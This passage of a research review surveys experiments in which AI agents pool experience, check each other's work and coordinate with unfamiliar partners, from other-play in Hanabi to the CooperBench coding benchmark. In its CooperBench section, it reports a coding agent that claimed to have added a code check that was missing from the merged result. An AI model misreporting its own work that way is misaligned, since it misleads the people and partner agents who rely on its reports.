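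In such a system, 1,000 machines that make one attempt each gain only as much as one machine that makes 1,000 varied attempts and keeps the best, though they finish sooner. The gain depends on how many of the attempts are independent. The best of 1,000 independent attempts is on average 6.9*b* above the average attempt. If copies of one model make such similar attempts that 1,000 are worth only ten independent ones, the lead falls to 2.3*b*. Of Anthropic's 30 agents, 18 chose the same name for a branch of code, which suggests that this is a real danger. A few different models may therefore learn more than many copies of one.

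*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies Henrich's model to people who learn with the help of AI. It assumes that people who let AI do most of the work halve both their copying loss and the spread of their results, while people who use AI only for suggestions reduce the loss by 20% and the spread by 5%. By Henrich's equation, halving both also halves the group's progress in each generation. In the simulations, groups that relied heavily on AI were ahead at first, but groups that used it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations.

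Each person still does better by relying heavily on AI, because a smaller copying loss raises their own skill immediately. But this reliance narrows the range of ideas the whole group can learn from. The ten restaurant-booking assistants face a similar dilemma. The result depends on the assumed percentages, but it shows one way a tool that helps each learner could slow the group's learning.

The main rival to the collective view is that a single learner can gather enough experience by itself. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued that AI will advance mainly by learning from its own experience instead of from human data. Sutton had earlier argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that computing power has driven progress in AI more reliably than building in human insight. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned without human games, is good evidence for the single-learner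 view. Leibo and colleagues report that it rediscovered standard sequences of moves that human players had developed, then discarded some of them in favor of new variations.

Go is unusually favourable to an agent that learns alone, because a computer can simulate the game exactly, play it millions of times and see who won. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and nobody can simulate a patient well enough to avoid the wait. A company could send out thousands of copies of one model to gather this experience, but by Henrich's arithmetic those copies would be a group. Even that company could not gather everything if hospitals did not share their records. The case for groups is strongest where experience is slow to gather, varied and divided among many owners, although only experiments can show whether agents that pool it do better than agents that learn alone.

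Leibo and colleagues' argument is also convincing for social skills. A machine that drove only on empty roads would not learn which side other drivers keep to. A machine can practise with simulated people, but it learns about real people only as far as the simulation is accurate, and real people change their behaviour in response to the machine.

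## Experiments in which AI agents pool what they learn

Researchers have built several systems in which AI agents learn from one another's experience. Most of them implement the cultural ratchet in software by repeating four steps. Agents try different things (variation), a test or a judge picks out what worked (selection), the system stores the result (retention), and agents draw on the store in later attempts (reuse).

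A single agent can also go through these steps. *EdgeBench* (2026) let an agent built on the model Opus 4.8 work on a task continuously for 12 hours, keeping its files and the feedback it received. The continuous run did better than the best of six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. For the same total time, experience helped more than extra tries, even without a group.

A group that shares may therefore beat agents that don't for reasons that have little to do with sharing. It may have made more attempts, read more text before each one, or used more computing power. It may also have more total experience, which one agent could have gathered alone given enough time. A convincing experiment would give the comparison agents the same number of attempts, the same amount of text and computing power, and ideally the group's whole experience. None of the main experiments does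 all of this, though some come close.

### Learning from the previous generation

The starting point in reinforcement learning is *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether a series of agents, each learning partly from the one before, can outperform one agent with a longer life. If each of *G* generations learns for *T* steps, the last generation has to beat a single agent that learned for *G* × *T* steps.

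In all their tasks, an agent must discover something hidden. In one, the agent guesses a secret sequence of digits and gains or loses a point for each guess. In another, it explores a small grid to learn the order in which to visit several goals, and sees only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, the travelling salesperson problem, it must find the shortest route through a set of cities, some of which are hidden.

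Agents first learned how to learn from others. During training, each agent shared its world with an "oracle" that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. The agent could always see the oracle in the first trial, less often in later trials and never in the last. It therefore had reason to watch the oracle, remember what it saw and not trust all of it. In the test, the best agent of the previous generation took the oracle's place. Scores rose from one generation to the next, and on every task the generations outscored the single agent that had one long life.

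This comparison is fairer than most because it holds learning time equal, at least along one line of descent. But each generation had several members learning in parallel, and the researchers' procedure chose the best of them to teach the next, so some of the gain may come from that selection. In a second version, every generation started with fresh random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A new agent may then avoid a bad habit that a long-lived agent can't unlearn. That would be an advantage of having generations, but it doesn't require a population. The older agent only repeats what it has learned while the younger one watches, so one machine could restart itself and learn from a recording of its earlier self.

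### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model plus a surrounding program that gives it tools, instructions and a workflow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, an agent edits this surrounding program and is then tested on programming problems. An archive keeps the versions that work, and any of them can become the parent of a new one. Each new version learns only from its own parent's record, so a useful tool invented on one branch doesn't reach the others.

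Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, removed this isolation. Their system picks two parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and, to a lesser extent, agents that solve different problems from those most similar to them. Each parent contributes four things to a common pool:

- the changes made to its program so far
- its attempt at a randomly chosen problem that it has not solved
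- the full log of that attempt
- the test result

A language model reads the whole pool and suggests improvements for each parent. Each parent then edits its own program, which produces two new agents.

The comparison system followed the Darwin Gödel Machine, with one parent and one child at a time. It produced half as many agents per round, so the researchers ran it for twice as many rounds, 60 instead of 30 on SWE-bench Verified (real problems from open-source software) and 40 instead of 20 on Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The best sharing agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the best isolated agent scored 56.7% and 68.3%.

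Later systems have surpassed these scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.3% on Polyglot with a fairly small open model, and 96.9% after running the same program on a stronger one. It used all 225 tasks, whereas Weng and colleagues' result covers 60. The gap between the sharing and the isolated system still matters, because both used the same language models, produced the same number of agents and cost about the same to run, roughly $13,000 each on SWE-bench Verified and $1,500 each on Polyglot. Extra attempts or computing therefore can't explain much of the difference.

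Weng and colleagues also provide direct evidence of how sharing helped. They identified nine tools that drove the improvements. The best sharing agent had eight of these tools and drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best isolated agent had five and drew on nine. Other branches of the isolated system had explored the four tools its best agent lacked, but that agent never received them.

The result still needs repeating. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaShare* that the 88.3% comes from a single run, and that two runs of the same system could differ because one found a good tool early. Each edit in the sharing system also drew on the records of two agents instead of one, so part of the gain may come from reading more records, regardless of which agent wrote them.

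Liu and colleagues explain why a second record might help. Suppose a task needs five parts of an agent's program to work. If the agent fails, at least one of the five is faulty. If it also fails another task that uses only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in those two. Alternatively, another agent may solve the first task using three parts that the two programs share. Those three must be sound, so the fault must be in the other two.

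The agent can make the first comparison from its own records, but the second requires another agent. Their system uses both, along with the usual edits based on a single failure. According to a mathematical model, an edit based on either comparison should be more likely to fix a fault than one based on a single failure. But their simulation gives both comparisons the same advantage, so it can't show whether another agent's attempt is more useful than a second attempt of one's own. Group-Evolving Agents doesn't test this either, because its isolated agent couldn't compare two of its own failures.

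MetaShare, which Bhutani and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to keeping the amount of computing equal. Its agents share short records of each change to a program and how much it raised or lowered the score, instead of raw logs. Before each new edit, the system retrieves up to five successful changes and the five worst failures, leaving out those made from the same parent. Every ten rounds, a separate language model, the auditor, is given the list of past changes but not the task, and it identifies kinds of change that the system has neglected. The system then drafts three edits, keeps one that passes basic checks, and tests it.

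To test whether drafting three edits instead of one could by itself explain the improvement, the researchers switched off the shared records and kept the three drafts. On Polyglot this version scored 28%, the same as the baseline with one draft, while the full system scored 45%. The full system had also switched to a different language model during the run, at the auditor's suggestion. With the original model throughout, it scored 34%, so sharing and auditing added about 6 points and the switch another 11. In predicting whether a scientific paper would be accepted, the version without shared records scored 72% and the full system 83%.

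Another control tested whether the agents did better simply because they had more text to read. The researchers replaced the real failure records with scrambled ones of the same length, and the score on Polyglot fell from 45% to 38%. The agents were therefore using the information about failures in the records.

Each of these figures is a median of five runs, so it is more reliable than a single result. But Bhutani and colleagues matched the number of drafts, not the total amount of text the models processed. Compared with the baseline, the full system used 0.6 times as much text for paper review, 1.2 times for Polyglot and 2.4 times for grading mathematics. The controls also can't show that it matters whose records an agent reads, because all the branches are versions of one program working for one owner. The pool works much like one researcher's laboratory notebook.

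Bhutani and colleagues add that shared records spread errors as easily as improvements. A change that makes an agent more cautious may lower its score, and every branch would then learn from the pool to avoid that change.

### Peers as checkers

The coding agents had tests to show whether a change worked, but *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) studied a group that had to judge its own work. The system, POLIS, contains four small language models from different developers. In each round it generates new problems close to the limit of what the group can solve. Each model answers alone, and the other three check the answer and reject it if any of them objects. The models then rank the accepted answers for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. After 1,024 accepted answers have accumulated, the models train on them.

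Zhuang tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, then removed parts of the system one at a time. The average scores were:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8% |
| Without training on accepted answers | 45.5% |
| The four models before any training | 41.5% |
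| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Without checking, the group ended up performing worse than when it started, because it stored its own mistakes and trained on them. Removing the shared memory lowered performance much less, by about 5 points, compared with 17 for removing the checking.

Extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and that each checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Three independent checkers all accept 51% of right answers (0.8³) and 2.7% of wrong ones (0.3³), so 95% of the answers accepted by all three are right, but nearly half of the right answers are rejected. Three copies that always agree do no better than one checker, and only 73% of the answers they accept are right. Consistent with this, Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster than groups of models of similar size, and that the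 weakest models gained most.

The advantage over learning alone is less certain. On average, each model did 2.9 to 6.5 points better in POLIS than with the best of six methods for improving one model by itself. But checking every answer three times takes a lot of extra computing, and Zhuang acknowledges that the amount grows with the size of the group. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms, such as a 63% improvement on a hard mathematics competition that was a rise from 3.0% to 4.9%.

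Peer checking is probably most valuable where nothing else can check the work. When a program can test code or verify a formal proof, a single model can use it to filter its own answers. Checks by other models are more useful for an argument in plain words, but three models trained on similar text are also most likely to share a mistake on such arguments.

### Notes passed between agents

Agents can also share notes without retraining. In *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), each agent turns its past tasks into notes on what worked and what failed. It keeps the detailed notes and sends the other agents a version without the original question and answer. Before a new task, an agent retrieves notes that seem relevant, preferring those that other agents used on tasks that succeeded.

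The researchers tested XferAgent with groups of two, four and eight agents, half built on one agent framework and half on another. Each agent practised on 20 questions drawn at random from a pool of 105. One agent, the same in every condition, then answered 60 new questions using the group's notes. The questions came from GAIA, a test that requires multi-step reasoning and tool use.

| Agents | Practice questions, counting repeats | Different questions, expected | Accuracy |
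|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 47.2% |
| 8 | 160 | 86 | 55.0% |

The third column follows from the random draws. Each agent misses a given question with probability 85/105, so *N* agents together should cover 105 × (1 − (85/105)^*N*) different questions.

Li and colleagues state that the number of agents and the total amount of practice rise together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) ran the obvious control with a different system, comparing ten agents that shared their notes with one agent that practised on all the questions itself. The ten agents worked through 50 questions each and succeeded 62% of the time. The single agent needed all 500 questions to do as well. Sharing cut each agent's work by nine-tenths, but the group learned no more than one agent would have learned from the same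 questions.

If this holds more widely, pooling mainly helps agents gain experience faster, which is still a large benefit where experience is slow to gather. The experiment doesn't cover experience held by different owners, and it doesn't support the stronger idea that a group can learn something from the same experience that an individual would miss.

The XferAgent figures are also noisy. The table averages accuracy over three levels of difficulty, and the hardest level has only 13 questions. With the eight-agent group's notes, the agent answered four of these correctly, two more than with the two-agent group's notes. Those two questions account for about 5 of the 14.6 points gained. In another test, with 45 questions, accuracy moved by up to 11 points when the researchers changed settings that turned out not to affect which notes the agent received.

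A larger test used 301 GAIA questions and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent got 48.2% right without notes and 52.2% with XferAgent, a difference of 12 questions. The five competing memory systems all did worse than no memory. The agent got 46.8% with only its own notes and 50.8% with only the shared ones. This is modest evidence that other agents' experience helped, but the three agents that shared notes all ran on the same model and differed only in the difficulty of the questions they handled.

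Li and colleagues also had agents go through the same 165 questions three times, updating their notes after each pass. The share of questions solved at least once rose from 56% to 75%. That share can't fall, whatever the notes contain, because a question solved once stays counted. The baseline without notes solved 52%, but had only one attempt.

### Whether agents use the experience they receive

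All these systems assume that an agent will act on a useful lesson it receives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering the experience given to agents. This experience was either raw, meaning the full record of an earlier task, or condensed, meaning a short lesson drawn from such records. They shuffled the steps in the records, swapped in material from unrelated tasks, or replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols. An agent that relies on its experience should do worse after these changes.

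On most tasks the agents did much worse when the raw records were damaged or missing, but damage to the lessons usually made little difference. This was true of single-agent systems and of one multi-agent system, and larger models were no better in this respect. In one system that gave agents only lessons, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols hardly did. The agents seem to have benefited from having text there, regardless of its content.

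Zhao and colleagues give several reasons for this. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models give more weight to what is immediately in front of them, and on questions of general knowledge a model often knows enough already. A group that shares advice such as "check the file before editing it" may therefore gain little, because any competent model already knows to do that.

Agents make the least use of short lessons, but a company would be more willing to give other owners' agents a short lesson with the private details removed than a full record of its work. MetaShare is a partial exception, since scrambling its failure records lowered the score. Its records are short, but they state what the change was and how much worse it made the result, which is more specific than most advice.

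Good experience can also mislead agents. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), reusing experience from other research tasks produced an average gain of 0.063 for a GPT model, 0.040 for a GLM model and only 0.001 for an Opus model. On another task, the paper compared a run that kept its memory with one whose memory had been erased. Both found the same main idea, but the run with memory kept refining its first approach, while the other tried a bolder version and did clearly better. Pooled experience could have the same effect on a whole group, since agents that read the same notes may start from the same place.

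### Texts that outlive their writers

The experiments so far measured how well agents did an assigned task. *TerraLingua* (2026) instead studied when a society of agents would build on earlier work without being told to. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, started on a 50 × 50 grid with limited food. They could move, exchange or steal energy, send messages and reproduce, and each lived for at most 100 steps. They could also leave texts on the grid for others to read and edit. A separate language model then read the logs and traced which texts drew on earlier ones.

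The researchers ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps. Some of the average results were:

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, short memory, readable texts | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Texts that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Memory of 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and the longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
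| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

In the standard condition, agents extended and combined one another's texts. A note proposing cooperation could grow into a protocol for sharing energy and later into a detailed plan. The longest chain of texts in each run averaged 175 links. When agents couldn't read the texts, the chains stayed short, and the groups kept fewer shared records and divided their work less. Giving each agent a longer memory did not make up for losing the texts on the grid. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected to gather food, and soon died out.

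*TerraLingua* concludes that moderate scarcity favours building on earlier work, since the longest chains averaged only 102 links where food was plentiful. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the plentiful condition also gave agents longer memory, which by itself went with shorter-lived populations. Populations in that condition lasted a quarter as long as those in the standard condition, so they had much less time to build chains. Dividing average length by average duration gives about 24 links per 100 steps with plentiful food and about 10 in the standard condition. However, the standard condition did have a larger share of texts far along their own run's longest chain.

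A long chain also doesn't show that the texts were useful. A language model decided which text descended from which, and no one tested whether later texts were better than earlier ones. The populations that couldn't read one another's texts survived the longest, which is the plainest measure of success in that world. The researchers suggest this was because these agents had less to process at each step.

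## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners

In most of the pooling experiments, one developer built all the agents and decided how they would share what they learned. Cars from different makers, or shopping agents that work for different customers, have no common designer to make that decision. Cooperative AI's fifth claim is that coordinating with unfamiliar partners is a separate problem, so agents can be good at a task alone and still fail at it together.

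The difficulty arises even when the partners want exactly the same thing, as when two drivers must both keep left or both keep right.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a single choice. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. The players share no names or positions for the levers, so they can tell them apart only by their rewards.

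An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that score 1 when both players pull the same one. Which of the nine it settles on depends on chance during training, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, but an agent trained by self-play never settles on that lever, because any other scores higher when its partner is a copy of itself.

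Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes the partner that an agent meets in training. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the first player follows strategy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π with the highest J. Other-play looks instead for

arg max over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, and E is the average over them. The agent looks for the strategy that scores best on average with a partner who plays the same way but may have given interchangeable things different names.

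In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. If the strategy is "pull lever 3", a partner with relabelled levers is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average score is 1/9. Shuffling doesn't affect the strategy "pull the tenth lever", which scores 0.9. A strategy that pulls the tenth lever with probability *p* and otherwise one of the nine averages 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9, which is highest when *p* is 1. In practice, the training program shuffles the labels separately for each player in every episode, so settling on a particular one of the nine doesn't help the players coordinate.

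Players using other-play would choose the tenth lever even if it were worth only 0.12, because that still beats the 1/9 they would expect from picking among the other nine at random. Two players with a shared convention would get 1, so the best strategy without a convention can score much lower than a shared convention would.

### What other-play assumes

An other-play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game always scores 0, because it pulls the tenth lever and its partner never does. Pulling one of the other nine at random would have scored 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues present other-play as the learning method that independent designers, such as rival carmakers, should agree on in advance. They argue that once the others use it, nobody gains by using something else. But carmakers who can agree on a learning method could also agree on some of the conventions directly, though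 a common method is still useful for situations nobody anticipated.

Even two agents trained with other-play can fail to coordinate. In one example, two players are rewarded only if they choose the same lever. One lever gives a reward of 0.9, and two others give 1.8 each. Choosing at random between the 1.8 levers also gives 0.9 on average, since the players will match half the time. Other-play therefore ranks the two plans equally, so agents trained separately may choose different ones and get nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes as informal Hu and colleagues' proof that other-play is optimal, and restates the problem as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels.

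The programmer also has to tell the algorithm what the symmetries are. People often do share labels. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York City would go to meet. People can answer this only by using what they both know about the city. If one of the nine levers were red, two people would probably both pull it and get 1, but other-play deliberately ignores such hints.

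### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on the card game Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to lay down five cards of each of five colours in the right order, scoring at most 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. A player can use a turn to tell the other which of their cards have a certain colour or number, and because each hint takes a turn, players give hints extra meanings.

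Agents trained by self-play invent strange meanings for their actions. In the card game Hanabi, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them for each player during training. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They also trained some of the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

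| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with the other 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents scored almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, so testing only in self-play would not have distinguished a method that averaged 22 points with strangers from one that averaged under 3. The prediction task helped slightly more than other-play did, probably because it pushed agents to base their play on facts about the cards, which are the same for everyone.

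One of the other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't break a convention that treats all colours alike, so other-play could not remove it.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, counting points earned before any third mistake. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Cross-play between such similar bots can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

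### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Hu and colleagues also tried training agents with a population of different partners, but this didn't produce good cross-play in Hanabi. They point out that the approach would fail in the lever game too, because a partner drawn from a population of self-play agents is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine levers, and the player has only one try.

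Training with a population has worked better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. A cook can watch its partner move and adjust, so it can use what it learns from training with many kinds of partner. A standard method, fictitious co-play, trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points. It saves copies from early, middle and late in their training, so that the group includes less skilled partners, and then trains a new agent with these fixed copies. Later methods add rewards that make the group more varied.

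Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, and that almost all of them trained and tested agents in the same kitchens. Jha and colleagues had instead trained one self-play agent in a great many computer-generated kitchens, and found that it also coordinated better with new people. This makes sense if habits such as always walking clockwise stop working when the layout keeps changing.

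Zhang and colleagues trained a group of self-play agents across many kitchens, then trained a new agent to maximise its average score over both random partners from the group and random kitchens. Other-play also averages over partners, but its partners are relabelled versions of the agent itself. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner. Its performance fell clearly when the researchers removed this prediction task.

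In a simpler game, two agents have to stand on the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained with the goals in one place failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Agents that had trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied positions and varied partners.

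In Overcooked, the combined method did best in the five standard kitchens, although its agents had never seen them and most of the competing agents had trained in each one. The researchers recruited 73 people online to play with six kinds of agent in two of the kitchens. The people scored highest with the new agents and rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating. The games were short and all the training partners came from one method, so it is unclear how well the result would hold in a real kitchen. Still, the result supports the idea that developers can train directly for unfamiliar partners.

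### Joining people who have conventions already

An agent that joins an existing group has to fit its conventions. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin study this mathematically in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025). Their agent sees records of people working together, then has to work with a new person whose preferences it doesn't know.

Imitating people for the whole interaction takes far too much data. If each partner has ten possible actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories by 100. Çelikok and colleagues' agent therefore imitates people only long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy that leaves the partner well off when the partner acts in their own interest.

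Their proof assumes that members of the group reliably reach good outcomes with one another and that each member adapts sensibly to any partner. Without the first assumption, the records may contain nothing worth learning. Without the second, a member might refuse to deal with the agent after a single slip, so the agent would have to imitate people perfectly. The model is a repeated game with a fixed list of actions, which is very different from an office conversation, but it gives a reason to doubt that an agent will be a good colleague just because it sounds like one.

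### Language models and unstated conventions

Working with an unfamiliar partner should be easier for language models because they can discuss what to do, but they still fail when coordination depends on a convention that neither partner mentions.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on a six-by-six maze. Each model saw only about half of the squares, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both partial maps.

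In one conversation between two copies of the model Grok 3, the first gave each square's row and then its column, while the second read the column first. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same squares under both conventions, so the second copy didn't detect the mismatch. The copies later disagreed about whether the path was clear, though either convention would have worked if both had used it.

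Speaking order also mattered. The researchers scored each pair by the fraction of the distance to the goal that its route covered, with 1 for a complete route. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when the weaker model did. When o3 spoke first, it wrote out its map and stated its coordinate system, and its partner tended to follow. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved a conversation that two weak models then finished. Some of the gap therefore comes from failing to state a convention at the start, which is easy to fix.

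Language models also still trail specialised agents in Overcooked. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the new language-model agent beat two earlier ones in every kitchen, but agents trained by reinforcement learning were stronger in most. The new agent was hardly better than one of its predecessors at predicting what its partner would do next. Its advantage came from acting on its predictions more often and duplicating its partner's work less.

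### CooperBench

The best-known evidence that capable agents make poor teammates comes from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), a benchmark of 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task contains two features to add to the same code. The researchers checked that the features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks their own solutions to the two features changed the code in conflicting ways.

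In the cooperative condition, two agents each get one feature to add and their own copy of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's work. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes, using a small model to fix trivial clashes such as formatting, and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features, so the total work is the same.

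Across five models, success was on average 30% lower with two agents than with one. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the leading models of the time, succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added a feature, larger groups also had more features to get right. But if features succeeded or failed independently, the extra features would have lowered success only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so they can't explain the whole decline.

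Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet succeeded about as often when they couldn't send any. Messaging did reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. Runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents used messages to agree on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines between them but failed because they never discussed the values that their code had to share.

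The researchers also read 50 failed runs and sorted them by underlying cause:

- In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner's work would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent asked its partner which approach to take and got no answer.

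Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training contributes to the first problem. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code has to take some claims on trust. The pairs that succeeded often got around the problem by making specific commitments, such as naming the exact lines each would edit.

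### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Later results on the same benchmark are mixed. In May 2026 the CooperBench team (2026) ran it with GPT-5.5, adding a third arrangement in which a lead agent and a member share a task list and notes, and the lead combines their work. In September *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a comparison on 47 of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In its own arrangement, two equal agents propose working rules when they run into trouble, and the software enforces the rules they adopt.

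| Model | One agent | Two equal agents | Organised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The gap had nearly closed for GPT-5.5, but two plain copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did only half as well as one. Part of the difference may come from the software around the models. On a sample of 50 tasks, two equal GPT-5.5 agents trailed a single agent by 4 percentage points in one coding program and by 14 in another. With Claude Opus 4.6, the organised team beat a single agent by two tasks out of 47, which could easily be chance.

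Du and colleagues found that some of the benchmark's tests required things the instructions never mentioned, such as the exact words "Editing failed", and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks. On the remaining 469, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66% of the time alone, 59% as two equals and 74% as an organised team, so the ranking of the three arrangements did not change. The exclusions favoured Relic, which reached 79% afterwards with a different model. Of the 147 excluded tasks on which Relic had an official result, it had passed 17, while the three GPT-5.5 arrangements had each passed between 39 and 42. Without the exclusions, Relic was level with the GPT-5.5 team.

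The CooperBench team found that GPT-5.5's remaining trouble was in combining the work. In 32% of cases, two agents working as equals had copied each other's changes until both handed in the same code, and one of the features was often lost. A lead agent avoids this by producing one combined version, but it keeps working for about two minutes after the other agent finishes. The team with a lead took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent.

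Having agents take turns also helps. In the CooperBench team's *CooperAgents* (2026), each agent built on the previous one's finished work, and success on a smaller set of tasks rose from 30% for one agent to 50%. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination entirely as a scheduling problem. Before the agents start, a planner would assign separate parts of the code to those working at the same time. It would also merge changes to a shared interface before the work that depends on them. According to the paper, this works only if the planner knows in advance which parts each job will touch and the agents stay within them.

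Outside programming, the strongest new models seem steadier as teams grow. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan tasks for teams of embodied agents such as robots. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable. The small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%.

### Which tasks gain from a team

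*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest controlled comparison. A revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and compares a single agent with four kinds of team, each given the same total computing budget as that agent. In the simplest kind, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers. The others have a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. The table gives each team's change relative to the single agent's score.

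| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team had close to zero effect on average, but the effect varied widely between kinds of task. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Even the team whose agents never communicated gained 57%, so most of the benefit came from dividing the search, and coordination added the rest. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps that must happen in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. Teams gave separate agents jobs such as checking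 the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The rule fits software repair and crafting, but some teams gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%. Teams gained little on web research and command-line tasks, where a single agent scored well below the threshold. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide. CooperBench's paired features overlap by design, so they are close to the worst case for dividing the work.

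These comparisons rule out the strongest version of cooperative AI's claim, that the ability to coordinate has nothing to do with individual ability. More capable models scored higher in all the arrangements that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested, and they also tended to do better in the paired mazes. The comparisons do support a weaker version, that a model's results when working alone don't predict its results with a partner. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeded half as often when two copies shared the same work. The Hanabi agents show this most clearly, since agents with almost identical scores when playing with copies of themselves scored anywhere from 2.5 to 22 points with strangers.

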